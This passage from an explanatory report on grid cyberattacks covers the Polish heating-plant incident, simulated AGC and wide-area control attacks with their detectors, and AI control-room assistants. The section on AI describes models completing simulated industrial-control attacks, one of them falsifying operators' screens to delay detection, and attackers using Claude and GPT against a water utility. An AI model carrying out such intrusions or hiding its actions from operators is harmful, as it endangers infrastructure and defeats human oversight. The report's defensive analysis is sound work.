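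If the distribution company had noticed the intruders, it could have shut the private network down. That override would have left the control room unable to monitor sites with no other link, and it would have removed the other sites' backup just as attackers were destroying RTUs at 30 farms. Blocking only the traffic between sites would have stopped the attackers with much less disruption, but somebody would have had to know that such traffic was possible.

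### Controllers locked against the plant's staff

The attackers studied the plant's network for a week. On 25 December they connected to three of its programmable logic controllers, small computers that run machinery by following a stored program. They returned on 29 December.

| Approximate time, 29 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 a.m. | The attackers become active in the plant's network |
| 7:00 a.m. | The attack on the control systems stops the steam turbine and water treatment |
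| 7:30 a.m. | Staff begin recovery |
| 10:10 a.m. | The attackers' last activity in the plant's network |
| 10:40 a.m. | The attackers reset the wind farm's mobile router |

According to plant staff, the attackers stopped the controllers and set a password that prevented anyone from restarting them or changing their programs. The steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use shut down. The attackers also made ten communication devices unreachable, almost certainly with an automated tool, and changed the devices' passwords to delay repair.

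An operator would normally override a stopped controller by switching it back on or loading a corrected program. The attackers had stopped the machinery and also blocked both of these methods with a password. Staff reset the controllers to their factory settings, which removed the password along with everything else, and then reloaded saved copies of the programs. CERT Polska credits this with shortening the outage.

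In 2015, Ukrainian crews managed without automation by closing breakers by hand, but staff at the Polish plant had to restore the automation. Closing a breaker is a single action, while a steam turbine needs continuous control of steam and speed, which a person could hardly provide safely for long. Recovery therefore depended on usable copies of the programs and on staff who could reach the controllers early in the morning between Christmas and New Year. Without those copies, engineers would have had to rewrite and test the programs while the plant was idle.

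Attackers can also target saved programs. If the plant had kept its copies on a computer that the attackers could reach, they would have had a week to alter them. Staff would then have loaded the attackers' program themselves, believing that they were undoing the damage. Keeping copies offline and checking that nobody has changed them would remove most of this risk.

### Recovery with the intruder still present

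Staff began recovery at about 7:30, but the attackers remained active in the network until about 10:10. During that time, the attackers might have stopped the controllers again as staff repaired them. A controller may be easier to attack after a factory reset than before, because the reset can also remove the owner's protections.

In CERT Polska's reconstruction, the attackers finished by opening the SCADA system's web page, probably to see what they had achieved, and then damaged the small controller they had entered through, which cut off their own route into the plant. The reconstruction does not include a second shutdown or suggest that staff drove the attackers out. If the attackers had wanted a longer outage, they might have waited until the turbine was running again and repeated the attack.

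The Ukrainian crews had put each substation under local control before closing its breakers. The equivalent at the Polish plant would have been to isolate its control network before resetting anything. The staff had no strong reason to do so, since they did not think they were under attack. Isolation might also have failed, because the obvious step was to disconnect the plant at its main firewall, and the attackers were coming in through the mobile link. Official isolation plans have the same weakness if they leave out a backup link installed years ago for another purpose.

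If the staff had had a full list of connections, they could have isolated the plant with little disruption. The turbine had already stopped, and the staff had their saved programs. The plant would have lost its data link to the distribution company for a few hours, though a telephone call could have partly replaced it.

### Service restored, evidence lost

The factory reset also deleted the controllers' logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could recover them. Investigators might have learned from those logs exactly what the attackers did, including on 25 December, when they connected to three controllers for reasons that CERT Polska still cannot determine. The attackers themselves destroyed evidence on the plant's mobile controller, which they left unable to start. Staff tried a factory reset on that controller too, and laboratory work recovered nothing useful from it.

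Investigators had to rely on evidence from outside the controllers that the staff reset. They had records of traffic inside the plant's network and connection logs from the mobile network operator. The wind farm's router also still had its login records, because its older software kept them even after a reset.

Because of the loss, for a long time nobody could say what the attackers had changed or how they got in. The owner needs to know both before trusting the plant's controls again. In the meantime, the same path may have remained open at other sites.

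Still, the staff were probably right to put service first, because it was winter and homes depended on the plant for heat. Plants can partly avoid the conflict between repair and evidence. A plant with a spare controller could load the saved program onto the spare, put it into service and set the locked one aside for investigators. Without a spare, staff could at least copy the logs before resetting the controller, if the lock still lets them read it. Sending logs continuously to a separate computer also helps, because then neither a reset nor an intruder on the controller can erase the only copy.

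### A contractor as the first suspect

Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant when the turbine stopped. The staff assumed the contractors' engineers had made a mistake, and the plant reported the event to CERT Polska only for information. According to The Record, Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, told the DEF CON security conference in August 2026 that nobody at the plant had recognised it as a cyberattack at the time.

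Their assumption was reasonable at first, because mistakes during maintenance are far more common than attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks cause one in 200 unexplained stops during maintenance, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 199. The staff then find that controllers have an unknown password and communication devices are unreachable. If these signs are 50 times as likely after an attack as after a contractor's error, the odds rise to 50 to 199, a probability of about 20%. Learning that attackers struck other energy sites the same day might multiply the odds by another 20, to 1,000 to 199, or about 83%.

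A 20% probability of an attack already justifies simple precautions, such as disconnecting outside links and saving logs before a reset. It might not justify keeping a heating plant shut in winter while specialists inspect it. The last piece of evidence made the biggest difference, and the plant could not get it from its own instruments. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks that day, so it handled the report as a possible cyberattack from the start. It now advises organisations to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

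The attackers may not have planned to strike during the maintenance work, but the timing delayed recognition of the attack without their having to falsify any measurements.

### Repairing the backup link

CERT Polska recommends that private mobile networks block direct traffic between connected devices, which would have closed this path. A wind farm's router could then reach the distribution company but not a heating plant. The organisation that manages the network can make this change for every site at once. Where two sites need to communicate, their owners should first consider what would happen if an attacker took over one of them. CERT Polska surveyed organisations that use private mobile networks and found that direct traffic between devices was commonly allowed in Poland. The team believes that this is also widespread abroad.

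The other recommendations are for individual sites, which often cannot see how the private mobile network is configured. CERT Polska advises sites that do not control the network to trust it no more than they would trust the internet. The device that connects the plant to the network should have access only to the systems it needs, and nobody should be able to change its settings from the mobile side. Sites should also replace default passwords, watch for unusual traffic, store the device's logs centrally and include the mobile link in security tests.

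None of this requires removing the backup link. A substation without one loses contact with the control room whenever its main connection fails, and storms cause these failures far more often than attackers do. But every backup link gives attackers another possible way in, and people are likely to pay less attention to a connection they seldom use.

On 29 December, blocking traffic between sites would have kept the attackers away from the heating plant but would not have protected the wind and solar farms, which they entered from the internet. The farms needed a second login factor at the firewall and better-protected RTUs.

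### A British generator in July 2026

In August 2026 *The Telegraph* reported that a cyberattack had shut down a small British power plant for four days in July. The suspected attackers have links to Iran. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* quotes the energy minister, Michael Shanks, who confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" without naming it. A government spokesperson quoted in LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days* said the wider energy system was never at risk.

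The published facts do not allow a useful comparison between the four-day shutdown and the short stop at the Polish plant. According to ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses*, the government has not disclosed whether the attack affected the plant's control systems or whether someone disconnected the plant as a precaution. If the attackers disabled the controls, four days is roughly how long the repair took. If staff shut down a working plant as a precaution, their override kept it offline for those four days, and nobody outside can tell whether that was necessary.

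Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, a company that sells security for industrial systems, told ITPro that, if current reporting is correct, the attackers found a controller exposed to the internet, erased its program and locked its owners out. That would closely resemble what happened in Poland, but Mueller did not claim to have investigated the plant. He also described it as a peaker plant, which runs only when the grid needs extra power. It might have stood idle for much of those four days anyway, so the amount of lost generation is also uncertain.

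A government source quoted in Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* said the plant was far below the size at which generators must legally report cyber incidents. Someone still reported the incident to the National Cyber Security Centre. Operators of other small plants may not report theirs, especially if they believe a contractor made a mistake. Investigators in Poland found the route through the mobile network only because a plant operator who believed this had sent in a report.

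## Simulated attacks on frequency and stability: how long operators have

None of the attacks in Ukraine and Poland threatened the frequency of a whole grid. Nearly all the evidence about attacks that might do so comes from simulations. Researchers can use these to measure how much time passes between an attack's first effect on the grid and the first serious harm, which investigators of real incidents can rarely reconstruct.

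A person can prevent the harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The detection time starts when the attack first affects the grid and ends when a person or a program notices. Deciding includes finding out what is wrong and choosing a response, and acting lasts until the response takes effect. The time to harm also starts when the attack first affects the grid, and it ends at the first damage that the response cannot undo, such as relays disconnecting customers. The probability that detecting, deciding and acting are all finished before then is a large part of $q$ in the override threshold.

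The times on the left add up, so a faster detector helps only where detection is the slow part. An operator who needs two minutes to decide will be too late for an attack that causes harm in three seconds, even with a perfect alarm.

### A false reading in AGC

An attack through AGC is comparatively slow because power plants can change their output only at a limited rate. AGC acts on the area control error (ACE), which measures how far an area is out of balance. Suppose an area is exporting exactly its scheduled amount and the frequency is 60 Hz, so the true ACE is zero. An attacker then falsifies a flow measurement so that the area appears to export 200 MW too much. The measured ACE becomes +200 MW, and AGC lowers generation until the reported export matches the schedule. If the plants under AGC can together reduce their output by 20 MW a minute, the cut takes 200/20 = 10 minutes.

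At the end of those ten minutes, the screen shows a balanced area, while the area is exporting 200 MW less than scheduled. Governors across the interconnection make up most of the difference. If they supply a hypothetical 2,000 MW for every 0.1 Hz drop, the frequency settles only 0.01 Hz low, which hardly anyone would notice. But the missing power has to come from neighbouring areas, and it could overload a connecting line already near its limit. On a small isolated grid, losing the same 200 MW would move the frequency much further.

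The harm from this attack grows minute by minute, so even a late override limits it. If an operator stops AGC after four minutes, the grid has lost 80 MW of generation, which the plants can restore in another four minutes at the same rate.

A false reading that follows the real flow but reverses the direction of each deviation is more dangerous than a fixed error. Huang, Satchidanandan and colleagues (2017) simulated this attack in *An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic Generation Control*. Every correction AGC makes enlarges the deviation it should have removed, and the frequency swings more and more widely. An operator watching the reported values might see nothing wrong for about six minutes, until several frequency readings exceeded their normal limit.

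In a milder version of the same attack, the frequency only occasionally leaves its normal range and soon returns. Huang and colleagues think operators might mistake this for measurement error and ignore it. The attack could then go undetected indefinitely, while AGC keeps using energy and making the frequency worse.

### Running an area without AGC

When operators suspend AGC, the plants stay at their last targets and only their governors still respond to frequency. According to Huang and colleagues, governors alone can hold the frequency between about 59.96 and 60.04 Hz, a range in which no relay disconnects customers. Operators already turn AGC off in some situations, such as the deliberate disconnection of a generator. A needless suspension therefore does little harm, so fairly weak evidence is enough to justify one.

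That range depends on supply and demand staying roughly matched, which becomes the dispatchers' job. They have to follow changes in demand, bring exchanges with neighbouring areas back to schedule, and keep some plants below full output as a reserve. If demand rises by a hypothetical 1,000 MW an hour on a winter morning, generation has to rise by about 17 MW a minute. A dispatcher who telephones plants to change their output in steps of 50 MW would have to call every three minutes, and would also have to restore any generation that AGC had wrongly cut. One person could probably keep this up for an hour or two, but would have little attention left for investigating an attack.

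Manual dispatch does not solve the problem of false measurements either. The review *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) warns that undetected false data can lead operators to take actions that endanger the grid.

Control rooms' standard defence against bad measurements is state estimation. Software calculates the condition of the grid that best fits all the readings, then flags readings that differ too much from it. This usually catches a broken meter, but an attacker who knows the layout of the grid can in principle falsify several readings so that they still agree with one another and with the laws of electricity. According to the review, this is difficult in practice because the attacker would need the same picture of the grid that the operators have.

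Frequency is the easiest reading to verify independently. It is nearly the same throughout an interconnection, so operators can check the value AGC receives with a separate meter plugged into a wall socket in the control room. To check a flow between two areas, they need a separate meter at the other end of the line or someone at the substation.

Huang and colleagues expect AGC to be suspended only briefly, because it uses few measurements and investigators can check them quickly. That seems optimistic if a crew has to drive to a remote substation. The longer AGC is suspended, the more the outcome depends on how many trained dispatchers are available.

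### A hidden signal in the commands

Huang and colleagues tested a detection method called dynamic watermarking. The AGC software adds a small random signal to the commands it sends to power plants. The plants respond to the signal along with the rest of the command, so genuine measurements of frequency and flow contain a faint trace of it. An attacker may know how the software generates the signal but not its actual values, and so cannot put the right trace into false measurements.

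To look for the trace, the software predicts how the grid should change from one moment to the next, using a mathematical model, the commands and the random signal. It then compares each prediction with what the measurements imply. Call the random signal $e$ and the prediction error $\zeta$. With honest sensors, the errors should be about as large as ordinary measurement noise makes them, and they should be unrelated to the random signal:

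$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} e(k-1)\,\zeta_k^{\top} \approx 0$$

Here $T$ is the number of samples in each check. If an attacker records an hour of normal measurements and plays them back later, each reading looks plausible and stays within the frequency limits. But the recording contains the trace of the earlier random signal, not the current one, so the prediction errors become related to the current signal and the sum moves away from zero.

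Huang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with four areas and ten generators, and on a 140-bus model of the grid in northeastern North America with 48 generators, nine of them under AGC. (A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect.) The software ran its check once a minute and flagged the replay, added-noise and reversed-direction attacks within about a minute in both models. The operator in the four-area model might have needed six minutes. If those delays applied to the 200 MW example, AGC would have cut 20 MW by the time the software raised its alarm and 120 MW by the time the operator noticed. The random signal did little harm, changing the variance of the frequency by 1.73%.

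After an alarm, the software suspends AGC without waiting for an operator to decide. Automating this step is reasonable because suspending AGC causes little disruption. However, an attacker could turn AGC off by sending false data crude enough to set off the alarm. The grid would then depend on governors and dispatchers, which is inconvenient but much safer than letting AGC act on the false data.

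Applying the method to a real grid would be harder. It requires the plants to carry out their commands as sent, and the check uses data on changes in demand across the whole grid. The model also has to remain accurate as lines and plants go in and out of service. A check every minute means 1,440 checks a day, so with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, AGC would stop needlessly about ten times a week.

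### Learned controllers and learned detectors

Suspension leaves the dispatchers with a lot of work, so other researchers have tried to keep automatic control running during an attack. *DRL2FC* (Dimitropoulos, Syrmakesis and Hatziargyriou, 2024) replaces the usual AGC formula with a controller trained by trial and error in a simulated grid under attack. The controller receives the deviations in frequency and in the flows between areas, and chooses the commands to the plants. During training it lost points in proportion to the square of each deviation, so it learned to return both frequency and flows to their targets.

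The researchers compared the learned controller with three conventional controllers on a two-area grid. The tests included a false frequency reading after a change in demand, false flow readings in both areas at once, and commands to the plants that were falsified by a gradually increasing amount during a change in demand. With ordinary changes in demand, the learned controller did about as well as the others. Under attack, it restored the frequency to its target, while the conventional controllers failed to hold it there.

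The published results are brief, with a plot for only one of the three tests. They also don't show how the controller would handle an attack unlike those in its training, or an attacker who had studied the controller. A controller that has learned to discount suspicious readings might also discount genuine ones in an unusual emergency. Operators would still need a simpler controller to fall back on, and switching to it safely is a separate design problem.

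Some grids may have to rely on automatic correction. In a microgrid, a small local grid that can run separately from the main one, frequency changes too fast for AGC's usual cycle of two to four seconds, let alone for telephone calls. In *Cyber-resilient Automatic Generation Control for Systems of AC Microgrids*, Huang, Wu and Ilić (2022) therefore combined attack detection with software that corrects the control signal, and had neighbouring microgrids help the one under attack. They tested the design on two connected microgrids.

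More recent work suggests that operators have less time. Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026), in *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids*, studied grids that use a faster control system alongside AGC. Sensors with synchronised clocks measure conditions in several regions many times a second. A controller uses these measurements to damp slow oscillations, in which the generators of one region speed up while those of another slow down. It adjusts the voltage regulators of individual generators, so an attacker who falsifies its measurements affects voltage as well as frequency.

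Haider and colleagues used optimisation to find the attack that would cause the largest deviations in frequency and voltage without being detected. To escape detection, each false reading could change no faster than the detector accepts as normal. In models with 39 and 118 buses, the attack produced 3.3 and 8.1 times the total deviation of normal operation. It pushed the frequency 0.5 Hz from its target more than twice as fast as an attack on AGC alone. The study assumes that protection relays act at that point. If the attack on AGC alone gave an operator a hypothetical ten minutes, this one would give less than five.

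The study then replaced the fixed detection rule with four kinds of detector that learn from records of normal operation. These reduced the attack's effect by between 15.5% and 55%, and in every configuration they stopped the attack from pushing frequency high enough to trip relays. An attack could still go undetected in every case. The outcome depended mostly on how much variation a detector accepted as normal, and little on the learning method.

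A stricter detector would leave the attacker less room but raise more false alarms. Haider and colleagues set all four to flag 2% of normal readings. A detector with that error rate, checking every four seconds, would raise about 18 false alarms an hour for each measurement. They then widened the limits where necessary so that their record of normal operation never exceeded them. The limits also widen automatically while the grid is recovering from a disturbance, when large changes are normal, so an attacker has the most room when operators are already busy.

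The simulated attacker knows the grid and the detector almost perfectly, so real attacks would probably do less damage. The researchers checked their model's normal behaviour against a real-time simulator connected to hardware, but nobody has tried the attack on an actual grid. For operators, the study is mainly useful as a warning against assuming that an attack on frequency will develop at the pace of AGC.

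### A sudden loss of power

An attacker who can disconnect a lot of generation at once can make the frequency fall without waiting for AGC. How fast it falls depends on the size of the loss and the energy stored in the spinning machines.

The inertia constant $H$ expresses this energy as the number of seconds for which the machines could supply their full rated power from their rotation alone. With a total rating of $S$, they store $HS$ at the normal frequency $f_0$. The energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so at frequency $f$ it is $HS(f/f_0)^2$. When supply falls short by $\Delta P$, the machines give up energy at that rate, and close to the normal frequency this works out as a fall of

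$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

If a 50 Hz grid with machines rated at 30 GW in total and an inertia constant of 4 seconds suddenly loses 1.8 GW of generation, its frequency falls by $50 \times 1.8/(2 \times 4 \times 30) = 0.375$ Hz per second. In Britain, relays begin to disconnect blocks of customers automatically at 48.8 Hz. If nothing responded, the frequency would fall from 50 Hz to that threshold in about 3.2 seconds.

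The machines would still hold about 95% of their stored energy at that point. The grid runs out of acceptable frequency long before it runs out of rotation, which is why inertia buys so little time. The same formula gives the following times to 48.8 Hz, again with no response:

| Sudden loss | $H$ | $S$ | Rate of fall | Time to 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 GW | 4 s | 30 GW | 0.275 Hz/s | 4.4 s |
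| 1.8 GW | 4 s | 30 GW | 0.375 Hz/s | 3.2 s |
| 1.8 GW | 2 s | 30 GW | 0.75 Hz/s | 1.6 s |
| 3.6 GW | 4 s | 30 GW | 0.75 Hz/s | 1.6 s |

In reality, governors and batteries start to respond during those seconds. Suppose they build up a matching 1.8 GW at a steady rate over four seconds. The shortage then averages half its original size, so the frequency falls by $0.375 \times 2 = 0.75$ Hz and stops at 49.25 Hz, and no customer loses power. Britain's operator plans for losses of this size. Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* gives 1,320 MW as the sudden loss that the British system can survive within its legal frequency limits, with a higher ceiling for rarer events. Rafael Narezzi, head of the security company Centrii, puts the ceiling at 1.8 GW. An attacker would have to exceed that ceiling or strike when part of the response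 was unavailable.

No operator can help within three seconds, and the first customers could lose power before SCADA updated the control room's screen. Any override therefore has to be automatic, and people can only influence it beforehand, by deciding how much fast response to keep ready and who may send commands to large groups of plants. After the relays have acted, operators rebalance the grid and reconnect customers as usual.

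Batteries make abrupt swings easier because they can reverse direction. If batteries supplying 0.9 GW switch to charging at 0.9 GW, the grid loses 1.8 GW, twice what it would lose if they disconnected. Some companies control many batteries remotely, so one compromised system could affect many sites. Narezzi points out that batteries earn money by going from full charging to full discharging in under a second, so a hostile swing would look like normal operation on a control room's frequency trace. He suggests looking for batteries that push the frequency further in the direction it is already moving, when they should be opposing it. The suggestion is untested because no such attack has happened, and his company works in this field.

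Diagnosing the cause of a blackout can take months. After the blackout in Spain on 28 April 2025, a panel of 49 experts needed until March 2026 to conclude that oscillations, voltage control and protection had caused it, without a cyberattack. Data from the plants that disconnected first was missing. An automatic response therefore has to react to the frequency or voltage alone, because nobody will know within seconds, and perhaps not for months, whether an attacker is responsible.

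### Load shedding chosen by machine learning

Load shedding, or disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid, normally follows a list that engineers drew up in advance. This works when the grid is short of power, because removing any large block of demand helps restore the balance. It can fail against an instability attack, in which an attacker links parts of the grid that normally have no connection. The attacker's software reads a measurement in one place and changes something in another, creating a feedback loop that makes a small oscillation grow. To stop the oscillation, the operator has to disconnect a load that breaks the loop, and the right load depends on where the attacker made the link.

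In *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025) simulated two attacks on a standard 14-bus model. The attacks differed only in the measurement they used. When the researchers disconnected the same load in response to each, one attack stopped and the other grew worse.

The proposed defence has two parts. The first is an alarm based on modified Prony analysis, an existing method that treats a measurement as a sum of oscillations and finds any that are growing. The second is a machine-learning model, which the alarm triggers. The model receives ten seconds of measurements from the whole grid and the number identifying one load, and predicts whether disconnecting that load would stabilise the grid. Repeating this for each load produces a list of safe choices. A person or another program can then choose from the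 list, considering other factors such as whether a load includes a hospital.

To train and test the model, the researchers simulated many combinations of attack and load, disconnecting the load ten seconds after the attack began. They used a set of rules to label each outcome, counting it as a failure if, for example, a voltage went far outside its normal range or an oscillation was not clearly dying away by the end. Only about half of the possible combinations, 12,808, gave usable cases, because many simulations stopped early or ran into software errors.

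The model classified 92% of 2,561 test cases correctly. That sounds better than it is, because disconnecting the load failed in 77% of the cases, and a program that always predicted failure would have scored 77%. The errors are more informative. These approximate counts follow from the published percentages:

| Actual result of disconnecting the load | Model predicted success | Model predicted failure |
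|---|---|---|
| Grid stabilised (599 cases) | 407 | 192 |
| Grid did not stabilise (1,962 cases) | 21 | 1,941 |

About 5% of the model's recommendations were wrong. Acting on one of these would cut off customers without stopping the attack, and might strengthen it. Tackett and colleagues made the model cautious to keep this number low, so it also rejected about a third of the actions that would have worked (192). On average, an attack had only one or two loads whose disconnection would stop it, so the model will sometimes reject the only useful choice. For many of the attacks, no single disconnection would have worked.

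The test counted combinations of an attack and a load, and does not show what share of attacks someone following the model's advice would stop. It also does not measure false alarms. Grids can oscillate without being attacked, and the researchers report only that the alarm detected the attacks they gave it. If a natural oscillation set off the alarm, the model would be assessing a situation that its training did not include. A needless disconnection would then result from two errors, the false alarm and the model's wrong assessment. The published 5% does not cover the false alarm or the combination of the two errors.

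A person would have very little time to use the list. The model needs ten seconds of data, and in the simulations those ten seconds began at the moment of the attack. On a real grid, the alarm would first have to detect the oscillation, and the model, the operator and the breaker would each take further time. The study does not establish how long an operator could wait before the grid became unstable, or whether a person or a program should make the final choice. Involving a person seems plausible only for attacks that grow slowly, perhaps over a minute or more.

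Data collection is another obstacle. The model needs measurements from every part of the grid, and SCADA is generally too slow to capture the oscillations. Local devices measure fast enough, but sending their data to a central computer causes delay. If each substation ran its own copy of the model, several might disconnect customers at once, and the combined loss of demand could destabilise the grid. For this reason, the researchers trained the model only on single disconnections, so its training did not cover a grid where a first disconnection has already failed.

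The study also assumes that the breakers still obey the defender and that the measurements are true. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test false sensor readings. An attacker who can link distant parts of a grid could quite possibly falsify a few measurements too, and might steer the model towards a load that makes matters worse. The researchers are all affiliated with Achilles Heel Technologies, the company whose simulator they used, and they present the work as a proof of concept. The study makes a good case that a fixed list is inadequate against this kind of attack, but a simulation of one 14-bus layout is weak evidence that the learned replacement is safe to connect to real breakers.

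### What AI can speed up

All the times given so far start when an attack begins to affect the grid. Before that, an attacker has to get into the control network and learn how to use it. This took more than six months in Ukraine in 2015 and, at the smaller heating plant in Poland, about a week and a half from the first search of the mobile network. AI can shorten this intrusion time considerably. The physical time that follows depends on how fast plants can change their output and how much energy is stored in spinning machines, which an attacker's software cannot change.

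The evidence on industrial systems is recent and fairly thin. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model started with access to a small, undefended network, so the result shows that AI can carry out such an attack unaided, but not that it could do so against a utility with working defences. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that earlier models had failed on the office-computer steps that come before the control system.

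AISI later tested models on better-protected networks, though not industrial ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to gain control of the research section of a simulated company. Despite its name, Zero Energy, the simulation contained no power equipment. It had automated protection on its computers but no security staff, and AISI had disabled the model's safeguards.

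*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test that the consultancy Booz Allen ran on real industrial equipment in a laboratory copy of a factory. In one run, an AI model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal functions. A skilled engineer could have made the same moves, but the whole job used to take several specialists days of work. One model found that it could send commands to controllers and falsify the operators' screens at the same time, which would also delay detection. Firewalls and other barriers slowed the models but did not stop them for long. In one run, though, a setting on the equipment blocked a remote command to start a motor, much as local control blocked remote commands in Ukraine.

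Booz Allen sells security services and designed the test itself, and the test involved a factory rather than a grid. AI has done less in known real attacks. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an intrusion at a Mexican water utility in which attackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to find a route to the control systems. The models sped up familiar methods, but the attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attackers had reached the equipment.

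Even so, faster intrusion makes fast physical attacks much harder for people to stop. When operators would have only three seconds to respond, they can intervene only before the attack begins, while the intruder is still moving through the network. If the intrusion takes six months, a weekly review of access logs has about 26 chances to catch it. If it takes 15 hours, there will probably be no review in that time, and if it takes 16 minutes, someone would have to be watching already, with permission to isolate the control network on an uncertain alarm. A shorter intrusion makes less difference for an attack on AGC, because operators still have the minutes that plants need to change their output.

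AI could also help an attacker choose when to attack. Halving the inertia constant in the frequency example cuts the time to the first disconnections from 3.2 seconds to 1.6, and inertia tends to be lowest when wind and solar farms supply most of the power. Forecasts of wind, sunshine and demand make those hours fairly predictable, so operators can keep extra batteries or spinning machines ready for them. This costs money whether or not anyone attacks, but it also protects the grid against ordinary failures.

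## AI assistants in transmission control rooms

Much of the AI built for transmission control rooms, which run the high-voltage network, helps operators deal with overloaded lines. Operators usually have minutes to respond to an overload, and a forecast may show it hours ahead, whereas a sudden loss of generation can leave them three seconds.

Operators can reduce the load on a line by paying power plants to change their output. They can also change the grid's topology, meaning the way each substation connects its lines, so that power takes another route. This switching costs almost nothing, but a standard test grid with 118 substations has more than 70,000 possible switching actions, according to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025). In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE, the French transmission operator, write that operators handle this by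 picking a few actions from experience and trying them by hand in a simulator.

### Tools that advise and one that acts

GridOptions, which the Dutch operator TenneT uses, automates the search. It starts from forecasts for the next 24 hours, calculates how much power each line would carry under different switching plans, and presents several plans that would prevent overloads. According to its developers' paper, *GridOptions Tool*, the plans balance security and simplicity differently and improve on the strategies operators already knew. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple switching strategies could reduce congestion by 10–20%.

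*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission control room. The tool shows evidence for and against each option, so operators compare plans instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer. They then carry out the chosen plan themselves. Koster's 2025 thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, based on work at TenneT, points out that information flows only from the tool to the operator.

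NESO, Britain's system operator, found similar topology software partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, though it considers the technology immature.

Researchers are developing AI assistants to advise operators in real time. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, list the information such an assistant needs: current measurements and breaker positions, the actions currently available, planned maintenance, market signals, and forecasts of generation and demand. The prototype in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) recommends switching actions in under a second and shows the probable result of each, leaving the final choice to the operator.

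RTE and TenneT are also partners in AI4REALNET, a European research project whose grid assistant, AINETUS, came out as open-source software in June 2026. AINETUS gives operators suggestions they can adopt and includes software that tries to predict when the AI itself will fail (Bessa, 2026, *AINETUS*). One intended use is to alert the operator when limited data rules out full autonomy (Jones, 2026, *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*).

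Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, has gone further and automated how it buys control energy, the extra output or consumption that corrects an imbalance. Its Optimizer predicts how much the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them itself. Steiner recounts in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that the Optimizer began as a decision-support tool that operators hardly used, partly because it was too slow to use. Swissgrid brought in interns to increase its use, and between January and May 2025 it turned the tool into an autopilot.

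Swissgrid's operators now check the results regularly, so they supervise the software instead of taking part in each decision. Steiner, who works for the company, does not describe how they would take the task back. Other control rooms may well automate such decisions too, because busy operators have little time to consider advice.

### Competitions on a simulated grid

Since 2019, RTE has run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Each entrant submits an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, to operate a simulated grid for a week at a time in five-minute steps. At each step, the agent can do nothing, switch lines at a substation or change the output of power plants.

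A line that stays overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnects automatically. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. The run ends as soon as any customer loses power. In 2020 the organisers added an opponent, a program that disconnects heavily loaded lines at random to represent both deliberate attacks and ordinary failures.

The 2022 edition used the 118-substation grid and scored agents on a scale where never acting earns 0 and completing every week earns 80. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), several established agents averaged between 37 and 42. They typically kept the grid running for 3.4 to 4.4 days out of seven, compared with 19 hours if nobody acted. The agents were useful, but an operator would still have had to step in often.

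### Warnings when confidence is low

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 edition of a competition, which had 100 participants and tested whether an agent could signal when an operator should step in. Agents had to raise an alarm before losing control of the grid and identify which of three areas was in trouble.

The organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget of at most three units, and no real operator took part. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered at 1.5 units a day, so an agent that had used all its units had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm. About once a day, the opponent disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours.

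An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. The organisers considered 35 minutes ideal, because it would give a person time to study the problem. An agent received 100 points for avoiding a blackout and lost 200 for a blackout without a valid alarm. If it gave a valid alarm $t$ minutes before a blackout, it received

$$S = 100\left(1 - \left(\frac{35 - t}{25}\right)^2\right) F$$

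where $F$ is 1 for the right area and about 0.67 for the wrong one. (The formula in the paper omits the square, but the paper's results fit only if it is there.) An alarm 20 minutes ahead that named the wrong area therefore earned 42.7 points. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of operating the grid determined the rest.

The two best agents each avoided a blackout in 16 of 24 simulated weeks. In the other eight weeks, the winner gave a valid alarm five times and the runner-up four times. Judging from their individual scores, only one of these nine alarms named the right area, which is worse than guessing. In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, an alarm came about ten minutes before the blackout, too late to count. In the seventh, an alarm came 75 minutes before.

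The late alarms often followed the loss of a high-voltage line. The opponent chose which lines to attack and when partly at random, so a real attacker who chose deliberately could probably cause more failures of this kind.

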